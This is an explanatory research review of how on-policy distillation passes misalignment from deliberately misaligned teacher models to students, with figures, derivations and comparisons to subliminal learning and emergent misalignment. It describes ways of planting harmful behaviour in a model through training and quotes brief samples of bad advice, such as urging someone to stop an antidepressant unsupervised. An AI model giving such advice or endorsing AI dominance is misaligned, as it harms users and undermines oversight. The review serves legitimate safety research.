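# Why on-policy distillation passes on misalignment: reinforcement of rare misaligned answers or a broader shift towards the teacher

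## What is on-policy distillation, and why is it odd that it transfers misalignment?

On-policy distillation trains one language model, the student, using scores from another, the teacher. The student writes answers to prompts, and the teacher, whose weights stay fixed, scores every word. The training algorithm then makes the student more likely to write words with good scores and less likely to write words with bad ones. Developers use the method mostly to pass on skills such as mathematics or coding.

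On-policy distillation can also pass on bad behaviour. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) paired students whose answers were mostly safe and helpful with teachers that give harmful advice. The students began to give harmful advice too, even though they had trained only on their own text. In this literature, a model is aligned if its answers are safe, truthful and helpful, and misaligned if they are harmful or untruthful.

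### Who writes the text, and what comes from the teacher

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and software draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. The notation $\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ means the probability that the next token is $y_t$, given the prompt $x$ and the tokens $y_{<t}$ written so far. Researchers mostly work with the logarithm of this probability, which is 0 for a token that is certain and more negative for less likely tokens. A rollout is one complete answer that a model samples during training.

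In supervised fine-tuning, the student gets finished answers and training raises the probability of each token in them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{data}}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_s(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $\pi_s$ is the student, and the answers can come from people or from any model. When the teacher writes them, the student learns which tokens the teacher picked but nothing about the alternatives. For example, if the teacher gave "rest" and "stretch" equal probability and happened to sample "rest", the student trains only on "rest".

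Off-policy distillation usually starts from the same teacher-written answers but passes on far more. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for the model that makes the choices; "off-policy" means that the text comes from some other source than the student.) At every position the student has to match the teacher's whole next-token distribution, with all its hundred thousand probabilities. The measure of mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they part:

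$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{off}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_T}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_s(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

*On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 guide from Thinking Machines Lab, the company behind the Tinker training service, points out that fine-tuning on a teacher's samples has the same objective as training on its full probabilities, because sampled tokens give an unbiased estimate of the distribution. The full probabilities give more precise information at each position.

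In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text it is trained on. The teacher processes each rollout in a single pass and returns the log-probability it assigns to each token. The student never receives text written by the teacher, and in the plain version of the method it also never receives the teacher's probabilities for the tokens it did not pick.

Thinking Machines Lab explains the appeal of on-policy distillation by comparing it to a chess engine that grades each of a novice's own moves. In the same analogy, learning from a teacher's text is like watching a grandmaster, whose games pass through positions that a novice rarely reaches. Reinforcement learning, which usually gives one reward for a whole answer, is like playing without a coach and hearing only who won.

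### The objective and the token advantage

The on-policy objective is a KL divergence with the two models in the opposite order, hence "reverse KL". It averages over the student's own samples:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{on}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_s}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_s(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

Off-policy distillation penalises the student for giving low probability to something the teacher writes often. Reverse KL compares the two models only on text that the student produces, so a kind of answer that the student never samples contributes nothing to training, however probable it is under the teacher. Askin and colleagues therefore expected the method to bring the student into line with the teacher on behaviour the student already tends to show, but not to cover everything the teacher might do. Thinking Machines Lab similarly say that fine-tuning can add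 tokens that the student would not have produced, whereas reverse-KL methods work within what the starting model already samples.

To minimise this loss, the algorithm gives every sampled token a token advantage:

$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_s(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A positive value means the token was more likely under the teacher than under the student, so the update raises the student's probability of producing it. A negative value lowers that probability. The algorithm holds $A_t$ constant during the update and moves the student's weights along $\sum_t A_t \nabla \log \pi_s(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$. This is the ordinary reinforcement-learning update with the teacher's scores in place of a reward, and Thinking Machines Lab says it takes a one-line change to some existing reinforcement-learning code.

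In an invented example, a runner asks what to do about a sore knee, and the student samples the answer "You can rest today".

| Token | Probability under the student | Probability under the teacher | Token advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| You | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| can | 0.20 | 0.40 | +0.69 |
| rest | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.92 |
| today | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |

The update makes "can" more likely after "You" and "rest" less likely after "You can". The first and last tokens contribute nothing because the models agree on them. Every word of this answer is harmless, yet the teacher's scores still push the student in a definite direction. The −0.92 for "rest" doesn't show what the teacher would have put in its place, which could be "stretch" or "sprint". The probability taken from "rest" goes to other tokens, and the student's own network determines which ones. In off-policy distillation, the student would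 have received the teacher's probability for "sprint" directly.

An early token affects everything after it, so the exact gradient of the loss for a whole answer weights every token by the sum of the advantages across the answer. In the example that sum is −0.22, so this one sample would lower the probability of even "can". Askin and colleagues derive this exact form but say they use a token-level estimate in practice. Thinking Machines Lab credits each token with only its own score, and reports that including the scores of later tokens brought no improvement.

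### Use in practice

On-policy distillation first drew attention because it needed less compute than reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab cites figures from the 2025 technical report on Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba. An 8-billion-parameter student that had already gone through off-policy distillation scored 55.0% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition. From that score, reinforcement learning reached 67.6% using 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% using 1,800.

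In developers' reports in 2026, on-policy distillation is most often used to merge models. A developer trains several specialists from a general model, each by reinforcement learning in one field, and then distils them all into a single student. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a student that rose from 89.3 to 94.1 on the 2025 AIME problems this way, slightly above the specialist that taught it. Safety alignment is one of the teacher domains, so Xiaomi relies on distillation to transfer good behaviour, which makes it less surprising that distillation can also transfer bad behaviour.

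*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that on-policy distillation from more than ten teachers entirely replaced a stage of mixed reinforcement learning. *Motif 3* (2026) describes seven specialist teachers, and *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) applies the technique to a model that assesses medical risk. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that the last step of this open-weight model's post-training (the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant) distils from the model's own earlier checkpoints to recover skills that later stages had eroded. Meta used on-policy distillation between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train a small model from its much larger Muse Spark (*Muse Glimmer 30B*, 2026).

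*On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026) says the multi-teacher form is increasingly common in frontier model development, and *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that public training libraries support on-policy distillation. But most of these reports come from makers of open-weight models, and they reveal little about companies that keep their training methods private.

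Not all of the developers use the one-number version. DeepSeek compares the full distributions at every position of the student's text because, it says, single-token estimates are noisy and often make training unstable. Motif's software can do the same, but for Motif 3 its developers used only the teacher's log-probability for each sampled token. Askin and colleagues tested this same version, which gives the student the least information about the teacher.

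### Emergent misalignment and subliminal learning

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad answers. In the best-known case, which Askin and colleagues cite from earlier work, a model fine-tuned only on insecure code goes on to endorse extremist politics and AI dominance over people. Askin and colleagues used this effect to make their teachers, fine-tuning an aligned model on 4,100 bad answers of a single type, such as medical advice. In one example, a user who feels well after nine months on the antidepressant sertraline asks about stopping, and the answer encourages them to stop on their own. A teacher trained on such medical advice also gives bad advice about money and sport.

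In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait of its teacher from data that do not show the trait. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) prompted a model to love owls and had it write only sequences of numbers. After fine-tuning on those numbers, a second model named owls as its favourite animal much more often. Fine-tuning on numbers from a misaligned model likewise passed on misalignment, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations such as 666. Neither manual inspection nor classifiers built from language models could reliably find the trait in the data.

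The effect did not occur when teacher and student came from different base models. Numbers from a teacher built on GPT-4.1 nano had no effect on a student built on Qwen2.5. Cloud and colleagues also prove a theorem that ties the effect to a shared starting point. Askin and colleagues cite a later report of transfer between different base models, so a shared starting point may not be strictly necessary. In the on-policy experiments, teacher and student both come from the same aligned model. GLM-5 also shares a starting point with its teachers, which are earlier versions of it.

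### The puzzle

When the teacher writes the training data, subliminal learning has an obvious route, because the teacher's choice of tokens can contain patterns that no reader notices but the student still learns. On-policy distillation removes this route, since the student trains only on tokens it wrote itself and the teacher contributes one number per token. The student also starts out aligned, and the prompts are benign. Reverse KL corrects the student only on text it already produces, and an aligned student seldom produces harmful advice, so one would expect little misalignment to transfer. Yet in the main comparison, on three open-weight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, the students ended up giving coherent but harmful or untruthful answers nearly four-fifths as often as their teachers.

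One number per token may be more feedback than it sounds. Askin and colleagues used 240 prompts, with at most five rollouts per prompt and 256 tokens per rollout, so one pass through the data can produce up to 307,200 teacher scores. But nearly all of those scores are for ordinary, harmless text, and it is not obvious how they could teach the student model to give bad medical advice.

There are two candidate explanations. The first is reinforcement, which Askin and colleagues call sharpening. In this account, even an aligned student occasionally samples a misaligned answer, and a misaligned teacher tends to give its tokens positive advantages. Each update makes such answers more likely, so the student samples them more often and later updates have more of them to reinforce.

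On the shift account, which Askin and colleagues favour, the teacher's scores on all of the student's text, including harmless text, move the student's whole distribution towards the teacher's. The student would then pick up the teacher's misalignment along with its other tendencies, even if it never sampled a misaligned answer in training.

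## How much misalignment does a student pick up from its teacher?

In the main experiment by Askin and colleagues, students trained by on-policy distillation gave misaligned answers 37% to 41% of the time on average, depending on the model, compared with 47% to 52% for their teachers. The same teachers also trained students by supervised fine-tuning and by off-policy distillation, so the three methods can be compared.

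### Making the teachers

The experiment starts with prompts that span three domains (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). Each of the 12 combinations has 4,500 prompts, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a good and a bad answer to every prompt.

A bad answer looks different in each task. Bad advice recommends something dangerous. A bad tutoring answer distorts the explanation, for example by saying that motocross riders should go as fast as they feel confident going, even when that is too fast for their skill. A bad critique praises the riskier text, such as a post telling new investors to put all their money into clean energy. A bad summary leaves out the warnings in the original passage.

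Askin and colleagues made each teacher by fine-tuning an aligned model for one pass on 4,100 bad answers from a single cell. They kept the other 400 prompts in each cell for testing. They made 12 teachers from each of three open-weight models: Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-14B.

Both teachers and students trained with LoRA, or low-rank adaptation. LoRA freezes a model's original weights and learns a small correction to them. In place of a weight matrix $W$, the trained model uses

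$$W' = W + s\,BA$$

where $s$ is a fixed scale, $B$ is a tall thin matrix and $A$ is a short wide one. The dimension they share is the rank, which is 32 here. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, the correction has 262,144 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million, or about 1.6%. A teacher therefore differs from the original aligned model only by this correction. The student starts as that same aligned model, with a new correction of its own to learn.

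### Training the students

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the 240 prompts used to train the students, 60 for each task, on 29 topics from addiction to travel. Askin and colleagues describe this set as benign and distinct from the cell that misaligned the teacher. But the prompts are still partly related to that cell, because they cover the same four tasks and their topics include health, finance and sports. A teacher misaligned on medical advice will therefore score answers to some health questions and to 60 requests for advice.

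Claude also labelled each prompt by how much room it leaves for a fluent, harmful answer, with 80 prompts at each of three levels. One high-room prompt is "I've had enough of my husband. What should I do?" The question is harmless, but it is easy to imagine a harmful answer. The amount of room matters because the reinforcement account depends on the student occasionally producing a misaligned answer during training.

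For supervised fine-tuning and off-policy distillation, the teacher wrote five answers to each prompt, 1,200 in all. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller Google model, scored them for alignment and coherence, and Askin and colleagues discarded any that scored below 60 out of 100 on either. For on-policy distillation, the student wrote as many answers to each prompt as the teacher had left after filtering. Askin and colleagues did not filter the student's answers in the main runs, and adding a filter hardly changed the misalignment rate.

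Every answer in training had at most 256 tokens. All three methods ran for three epochs (passes through the prompts) in batches of eight answers, or at most 150 updates per epoch. Askin and colleagues tried six learning rates for each method and reported the best run, presumably the one with the most transfer. They say the results changed little over a thirtyfold range of learning rates.

### Judging the answers

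The headline rates come from 400 held-out prompts in each of the 12 cells. Each model answered every prompt once, in up to 600 tokens, which gives 4,800 answers per student. The test set includes the cell whose bad answers misaligned the teacher, so the averages combine that cell with topics and tasks on which the teacher saw no bad answers.

Gemini 2.5 Flash scored each answer twice, once for alignment, from 0 to 100, and once for coherence. The alignment prompt included a definition of good and bad answers for that cell and a few scored examples. The coherence prompt included an instruction to ignore safety. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence. The coherence threshold filters out garbled text. The calculation excludes refusals and answers the judge could not score.

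To check the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, one person labelled 400 random answers. The judge agreed with that person on 96% of the tutoring answers, 92% of the advice and critique answers, and 88% of the summaries. A second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, also rescored a sample of answers, and its alignment scores correlated at 0.87 with Gemini's. This is decent agreement, but the checked answers came from models, mainly Qwen2.5-14B, that Askin and colleagues had fine-tuned directly on bad answers. Nobody checked the judge separately on distilled students, whose bad answers may be milder and harder to classify. Gemini 2.5 Flash had also selected the bad answers used to train the teachers, so any bias in how it classifies misalignment could affect both the training and the test.

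Askin and colleagues acknowledge that another judge or rubric could change the percentages, and expect the comparisons between methods to be more stable.

### The misalignment rates

Each number below averages over all 12 teachers and all 12 test cells.

| Misalignment rate (%) | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-3-7B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 52.1 | 46.5 | 49.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 29.8 | 26.3 | 27.1 |
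| On-policy distillation | 41.2 | 36.5 | 38.9 |
| Off-policy distillation | 39.9 | 36.0 | 39.7 |

On-policy students, which learn from the teacher's scores on text they write themselves, reach 78% to 79% of their teacher's misalignment rate on all three models. Students trained by supervised fine-tuning on text the teacher wrote reach only 54% to 57%, but the filter had removed the worst of that text.

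These averages have no matching rate for the untrained student. Askin and colleagues report that rate only for Llama, in a smaller comparison that uses advice and critique tasks in medicine and sports. In that comparison, the untrained model is misaligned in 6.7% of answers, the teachers in 83.3% and the on-policy students in 67.2%, so on-policy distillation closes 79% of the gap between the untrained model and the teacher. The 6.7% is not a suitable baseline for the averages in the table, because models give far more misaligned answers on advice and critique tasks than on summarization.

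The 6.7% also doesn't measure how often an untrained student gives misaligned answers to the 240 training prompts, and the reinforcement account depends on that rate. It does suggest that such answers are uncommon but not extremely rare, at least on questions that invite them.

### Progress over three epochs

Askin and colleagues also measured the Llama and Qwen students after each epoch. The Qwen rows here show the mean rate across the four teacher tasks.

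| Misalignment rate (%) | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, supervised fine-tuning | 31.9 | 33.0 | 33.5 |
| Llama, on-policy | 34.8 | 40.8 | 42.2 |
| Llama, off-policy | 40.2 | 43.0 | 43.5 |
| Qwen, supervised fine-tuning | 25.1 | 30.5 | 31.2 |
| Qwen, on-policy | 34.0 | 39.4 | 41.3 |
| Qwen, off-policy | 40.8 | 40.1 | 40.7 |

The misalignment rate levels off by the second epoch under supervised fine-tuning and off-policy distillation, and off-policy Qwen students reach their final rate after the first. On-policy students start about six points lower than off-policy students. Most of their gain after the first epoch comes in the second, but their rate keeps rising through the third. Askin and colleagues report that it levels off after that.

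If reinforcement were the cause, misalignment would climb more slowly, since misaligned answers have to become more common before training can reinforce many of them. But the noisier signal from single-token scores would also slow the climb. The three measurements can't separate these explanations, because the on-policy students had already passed 80% of their final rate by the first one, after roughly 150 updates. Any slow start would have happened before then.

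The third-epoch rates in the epoch table also differ from the rates in the headline table, although both tables report the best runs after three epochs. For Llama, the rates in the headline table are 41.2% for on-policy distillation, 39.9% for off-policy distillation and 29.8% for supervised fine-tuning. In the epoch table they are 42.2%, 43.5% and 33.5%. On-policy distillation therefore leads off-policy distillation by 1.3 points in the headline table but trails it by 1.3 points in the epoch table. For Qwen, on-policy distillation trails in the headline table and leads in the epoch table. The paper doesn't explain why the tables differ.

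The two kinds of distillation are therefore best treated as tied. Their lead over supervised fine-tuning is much more reliable, since it is at least 8.7 points for every model in both tables.

### The teacher's task matters more than its domain

How misaligned a student becomes depends heavily on which task its teacher learned to do badly. These are the Llama averages over all 12 test cells:

| Teacher's task | Teacher (%) | Supervised fine-tuning (%) | On-policy (%) | Off-policy (%) |
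|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring | 69.4 | 41.5 | 59.2 | 54.9 |
| Advice | 59.6 | 33.7 | 46.5 | 45.7 |
| Critique | 56.7 | 28.4 | 41.3 | 40.4 |
| Summarization | 22.7 | 15.4 | 17.7 | 18.6 |

The on-policy rates span more than 40 percentage points. The teacher's domain makes far less difference. For Qwen, on-policy students average 37.6% with medical teachers, 38.2% with sports teachers and 41.0% with finance teachers.

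Much of the difference in misalignment between tasks is already present in the teachers. Summarization teachers are the least misaligned, perhaps partly because they trained on milder material. When selecting bad summaries, Askin and colleagues accepted alignment scores up to 40 instead of 30, because they found that the stricter limit missed summaries that left out important caveats. On-policy students' misalignment rates vary less between tasks when measured as a share of their teacher's rate, from 73% for critique to 85% for tutoring.

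Misalignment also tends to show up most on the task the teacher learned to do badly. After off-policy distillation from a medical-advice teacher, a Llama student gave misaligned answers to 63.5% of requests for financial advice but only 18.0% of requests for medical summaries. Changing the topic reduced misalignment less than changing the task did, although misalignment on summaries is low with most teachers. There are exceptions, such as a Qwen student with a medical-tutoring teacher, which gave misaligned answers to 74.8% of medical advice requests but only 45.2% of finance tutoring requests. Its misalignment followed the topic more than the task.

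All students of a given base model drew on the same pool of 240 prompts, with equal numbers for each task. The prompts alone therefore can't explain why students of different teachers differ so much, so most of the difference must come from the teacher. Either explanation of the transfer fits this, since a teacher that often tutors badly could reinforce the student's occasional bad tutoring or pull the student's whole distribution towards its own.

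### The causes that Askin and colleagues suggest

Askin and colleagues offer several plausible but unestablished causes for the differences between methods. They suggest that supervised fine-tuning is weak because it gives the student little information about the teacher's probabilities. This explanation is reasonable for a set of at most 1,200 answers. With many more answers, the sampled tokens would reflect those probabilities more closely, and the gap to off-policy distillation should narrow. Training on the same answers for more epochs would not have that effect, which is consistent with the early levelling-off.

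They suggest that students stay below their teachers because the filter removes openly misaligned text from the training data. That could explain the shortfall in supervised fine-tuning and off-policy distillation, but not in on-policy distillation, where the main runs had no filter and students still ended more than a fifth below their teachers. A likelier reason there is that reverse KL corrects the student only on text that the student samples.

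They attribute the strength of on-policy distillation to the teacher scoring text the student is likely to write, so the corrections apply where the student will later use them. They add that repeated sampling may give the teacher more chances to influence the student, because each new batch of answers reflects the student's training so far. Reinforcement would need this kind of feedback, but a student whose whole distribution is moving towards the teacher would also write different text in each batch, so the suggestion doesn't favour either account.

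## How could reinforcing rare misaligned answers produce the effect?

In the reinforcement account, the effect comes from the few misaligned answers that an aligned student already samples. The difficulty is that so few answers, among many harmless ones, have to turn a mostly safe model into one that misbehaves nearly four-fifths as often as its teacher.

### On-policy distillation as reinforcement learning

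For one prompt $x$, the on-policy loss is a sum over every answer $y$ that the student could give:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_y \pi_s(y \mid x)\,\big[\log \pi_s(y \mid x) - \log \pi_T(y \mid x)\big]$$

Training changes only $\pi_s$, so the product rule gives two terms:

$$\nabla\mathcal{L} = \sum_y \nabla\pi_s(y \mid x)\,\big[\log \pi_s(y \mid x) - \log \pi_T(y \mid x)\big] + \sum_y \pi_s(y \mid x)\,\nabla\log \pi_s(y \mid x)$$

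The last term equals $\sum_y \nabla\pi_s(y \mid x)$, which is zero because the probabilities of all answers always add up to 1. In the remaining term, $\nabla\pi_s = \pi_s \nabla\log\pi_s$ turns the sum into an average over the student's own samples. A step that lowers the loss therefore moves the weights along

$$-\nabla\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_s}\big[A(y)\,\nabla\log \pi_s(y \mid x)\big], \qquad A(y) = \log \pi_T(y \mid x) - \log \pi_s(y \mid x)$$

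This is the policy gradient, the basic update of reinforcement learning, with the summed token advantages $A(y)$ as the reward.

The last term is zero, so adding the same constant to every $A(y)$ changes nothing on average. Only differences in score between answers have an effect.

### A two-class model

A simple model, invented here for illustration, shows how strong the reinforcement would be. In this model, every possible answer is either misaligned or ordinary, and answers within each class don't differ. The student gives a misaligned answer with probability $p$ and the teacher with probability $q$. Training adjusts the student's log-odds of a misaligned answer, $\text{logit}\,p = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$.

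With probability $p$ the student samples a misaligned answer, whose advantage is $\log\frac{q}{p}$. With probability $1-p$ it samples an ordinary answer, whose advantage is $\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$. Raising the log-odds by a small amount raises $\log p$ by $1-p$ times that amount and lowers $\log(1-p)$ by $p$ times that amount. The expected push on the log-odds is therefore

$$p(1-p)\log\frac{q}{p} \;-\; (1-p)\,p\,\log\frac{1-q}{1-p} \;=\; p(1-p)\,\big[\text{logit}\,q - \text{logit}\,p\big]$$

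The term in brackets measures how much more misaligned the teacher is than the student. The factor $p(1-p)$ is small when misaligned answers are rare, because the student then rarely samples one for the teacher to reward.

If $p = 5\%$, a little below the untrained Llama model's 6.7%, and $q = 50\%$, close to the average teacher, the bracket is 2.94 and $p(1-p)$ is 0.0475. The push is their product, 0.140. About 0.109 of that comes from rewarding misaligned answers, and the other 0.031 comes from ordinary answers, which the teacher scores negatively. A filter that discarded misaligned answers would therefore weaken this push without removing it.

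If $p$ is 0.01%, the models differ much more and the bracket rises to 9.21, but the push falls to about 0.0009, roughly 150 times weaker. The table keeps $q$ at 50% and assumes 1,200 rollouts, the maximum in one epoch of training.

| Student's misalignment rate $p$ | Expected push | Misaligned answers expected in 1,200 rollouts | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.0009 | 0.12 | 11% |
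| 0.1% | 0.007 | 1.2 | 70% |
| 1% | 0.045 | 12 | over 99% |
| 5% | 0.140 | 60 | over 99% |
| 18% | 0.224 | 216 | over 99% |
| 40% | 0.097 | 480 | over 99% |

If 5% of the student's answers are misaligned, the first epoch includes about 60 of them, and their number grows as training goes on. At a rate of 0.01%, the student would most likely sample none in that epoch.

The push grows with $p$ up to about 18% and then shrinks as the student approaches the teacher. Misalignment would therefore follow an S-shaped curve, and the flat start can be very long. If the log-odds moved in proportion to the push, the climb from 0.01% to 5% would take nearly 90 times as long as the climb from 5% to 40%. The account is therefore plausible for a student that starts at a few per cent, but not for one that starts at a few hundredths of a per cent. Llama's 6.7% is high enough, but its rate in training may be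 lower because a third of the training prompts leave little room for misaligned answers.

### Wording, single words and spread

Treating all misaligned answers as interchangeable hides a problem. The student and the teacher may word their bad answers differently, and the teacher then scores the student's version poorly even though it often gives harmful advice itself. Let $K_M$ be the KL divergence between the two models' distributions within the misaligned class, and $K_O$ the same quantity within the ordinary class. The push on the log-odds becomes

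$$p(1-p)\,\big[\text{logit}\,q - \text{logit}\,p - (K_M - K_O)\big]$$

At $p = 5\%$, a difference of 2.94 between $K_M$ and $K_O$ cancels the push. Over a 256-token answer, that is only about 0.01 per token. A teacher fine-tuned on bad answers that Gemini wrote could easily differ from the student by that much.

Askin and colleagues' training partly avoids this problem, because their token-level estimate credits each word mainly with its own score. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, derive the gradient at a single position in the text. In their formula, the push on a candidate token $v$ is

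$$\pi_s(v)\,\big[A(v) - \bar{A}\big]$$

where $\bar{A}$ is the average advantage at that position over the student's own choices. With only two candidates, this is the two-class formula again. It can therefore describe a fork in an answer, such as the choice between "rest" and "sprint" for the runner with a sore knee. If the teacher favours "sprint", training can reinforce that word whatever the wording of the rest of the answer. Piskorz and colleagues point out that the gradient vanishes as the student's probability for a token approaches zero, even if the teacher gives the token a high probability.

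Emergent misalignment also makes the reinforcement account more plausible, because rewarding bad answers on a few topics may affect answers on others. Askin and colleagues cite earlier work in which narrow harmful fine-tuning led more easily to general misbehaviour than to misbehaviour confined to one field. Sixty reinforced answers about health and money could therefore affect answers about sport.

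The misalignment rate may also understate how much bad material the student produces. An answer counts as misaligned only if it scores below 30 out of 100, and the teacher could equally reward a careless answer that scores 45. But the more the reinforcement account depends on mild faults and single words in otherwise decent answers, the less it differs from the shift account. The two remain distinct only if reinforcement means raising the probability of answers, or parts of answers, that a reader would recognise as bad.

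### Two meanings of sharpening

Askin and colleagues call the reinforcement hypothesis "sharpening", but Huang and colleagues use the word differently. In their "sharpening mechanism", a model becomes more likely to give the answers it already favours, without a teacher. This should make misbehaviour rarer in an aligned model. For example, squaring the probabilities of aligned and misaligned answers and rescaling them to add up to 1 would cut a 5% misalignment rate to about 0.3%.

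A mathematics experiment in *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) shows this loss of rare answers. It compared several training methods on the small model Qwen3-1.7B. One of them, test-time reinforcement learning, uses no teacher or answer key. It treats the model's most common answer as correct and rewards agreement with it. On the 2024 AIME problems, average accuracy rose from 13.4% to 19.9%, but the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts fell from 40% to 30%. Some correct answers had been too rare to be treated as correct, and training made them rarer.

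In the reinforcement account, a rare misaligned answer becomes more common because the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does. An aligned teacher would give the same answer a lower probability than the student does, making it rarer.

### Does reinforcement learning only amplify?

Researchers who study reasoning models disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it more likely to produce answers it could already produce. They usually compare pass@1, the accuracy of a single attempt, with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If training only makes existing answers more likely, pass@1 should rise while pass@k hardly changes for large $k$, since the original model would also find those answers given enough attempts.

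Piskorz and colleagues, citing a 2025 paper by Yue and colleagues, say that gains in pass@1 do not always carry over to higher $k$. In their own distillation runs on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, students trained on their own text reached similar pass@1 with forward KL (the direction used in off-policy distillation) and reverse KL, but pass@10 was clearly lower with reverse KL. However, Yuan and colleagues argued in 2026 that models learn new skills in reinforcement learning by composing old ones.

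Ding and Zhang's results are only weak evidence for new abilities. Averaged over three mathematics competitions, reinforcement learning with checked answers raised pass@32 from 31.1% to 54.4%, and on-policy distillation reached the same figure. But 32 attempts are too few to detect most rare answers, since a solution that a model finds once in 1,000 attempts has only a 3% chance of appearing. Ding and Zhang also sampled only from the most likely tokens, which together hold 80% of the probability at each step, so some rare solutions could never appear. They concede that their training method may not greatly extend what a model can reach.

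The reinforcement account doesn't depend on which side of this dispute is right. Both sides accept that reinforcement learning can make an existing behaviour more common, and a student that already gives misaligned answers 5% of the time doesn't need to learn a new one.

### Mathematics training without the teacher

Ding and Zhang claim that much of the benefit of on-policy distillation may not come from the teacher. Their student model was Qwen3-1.7B with its "thinking mode" switched off, so it did not reason at length before answering.

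They first checked whether the teacher's scores had the right sign. For each of 500 problems, they took one correct and one incorrect answer from the student and looked at the token advantages on the final result, which the student writes in a box. They called a score noisy if it was negative on a correct result or positive on an incorrect one. With a 4-billion-parameter teacher, 30.6% of the scores were noisy, compared with 34.7% for a 30-billion-parameter teacher and 50.6% for a 235-billion-parameter one. The largest teacher gave negative scores to almost every result, including 97.8% of the correct ones.

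Ding and Zhang then trained one student on all rollouts, one only on rollouts with noisy scores and one only on rollouts without them. All three students reached similar accuracy after a similar number of updates. Ding and Zhang take this as a sign that the gains may not come from imitating the teacher. That inference is weak, because a few tokens in the box are enough for a rollout to count as noisy. The untrained student's answers averaged about 4,500 tokens in evaluation, and the teacher's scores on the rest of a noisy rollout may have been good.

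Ding and Zhang's tests on individual tokens are more convincing. More than half of all tokens had an advantage smaller than 0.0001 in size, mostly because both models gave them a probability close to 1. Training only on the tokens with the highest student probability brought no noticeable improvement, with either the teacher's scores or random numbers. Training on the 20% of tokens with the lowest student probability worked about as well as training on all of them.

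Next they removed the teacher and gave each of those unlikely tokens a fixed advantage of −0.5. The student improved about as much as it had with the 4-billion-parameter teacher. With a fixed advantage of +0.2 instead, the model's answers shrank to almost nothing and then turned to gibberish, all within 40 updates.

The derivation above helps explain why a constant penalty can work. If every sampled token had the same advantage, the updates would cancel on average. Ding and Zhang applied the penalty only to the least likely fifth of tokens, so it made those tokens less likely without being cancelled by updates to the likely ones. They then made the penalty larger where the student was less certain of the next token. Average accuracy over the three competitions was 9.6% before training, 22.2% after distillation from the 4-billion-parameter teacher and 35.8% with this teacher-free method.

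### Why the result may not hold for misalignment

The mathematics student seems to have had the necessary skill before training. The untrained model scored 46.6% on the 2024 AIME problems with thinking mode on. After training with the teacher-free method, it scored 48.9% with thinking mode off, and its answers grew from about 4,500 tokens to 23,000. When Ding and Zhang excluded positions where words such as "wait" or "but" were among the student's top choices, most of the improvement disappeared. Penalising unlikely tokens apparently restored the model's long, self-correcting reasoning.

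An aligned model may also have some capacity for harmful advice, but a fixed penalty on unlikely tokens should make that advice rarer, because the token that starts it is usually unlikely for such a model. For reinforcement to explain the effect, the teacher must give some of these unlikely tokens positive advantages, which the mathematics student did not need.

A fixed penalty is also the same for every teacher, so it can't explain why students of tutoring teachers became so much more misaligned than students of summarization teachers.

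One part of Ding and Zhang's work probably carries over to misalignment. If learning happens mostly at unlikely tokens, the few places where an aligned student starts to give a misaligned answer could affect training far more than their share of the text would suggest. This remains a guess, because Ding and Zhang studied only mathematics and code, in models of up to 9 billion parameters.

### Evidence that the teacher matters in mathematics too

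Li, Zuo and colleagues found cases in which the choice of teacher decided the outcome (*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, ICML, 2026). In their clearest experiment, they distilled a model back towards its earlier version. The student was JustRL-1.5B, a mathematics model made by applying reinforcement learning to R1-Distill-1.5B, and the teacher was R1-Distill-1.5B. The student's performance fell almost exactly to its level before reinforcement learning.

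A 7-billion-parameter teacher from the same family as the earlier version scored slightly higher than JustRL on the benchmarks, yet it reduced the student's performance to almost the same level as the earlier version had. A general benefit from suppressing unlikely tokens would not explain this loss of skill. The student was taking on something specific to those teachers, which Li and colleagues call their thinking pattern.

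In the forward direction, with R1-Distill-1.5B as the student, distilling from JustRL closed more than 80% of the gap between student and teacher, while distilling from the 7-billion-parameter teacher brought no gain. In the misalignment experiments, as in the successful pair, the teacher is a further-trained copy of the student's starting model.

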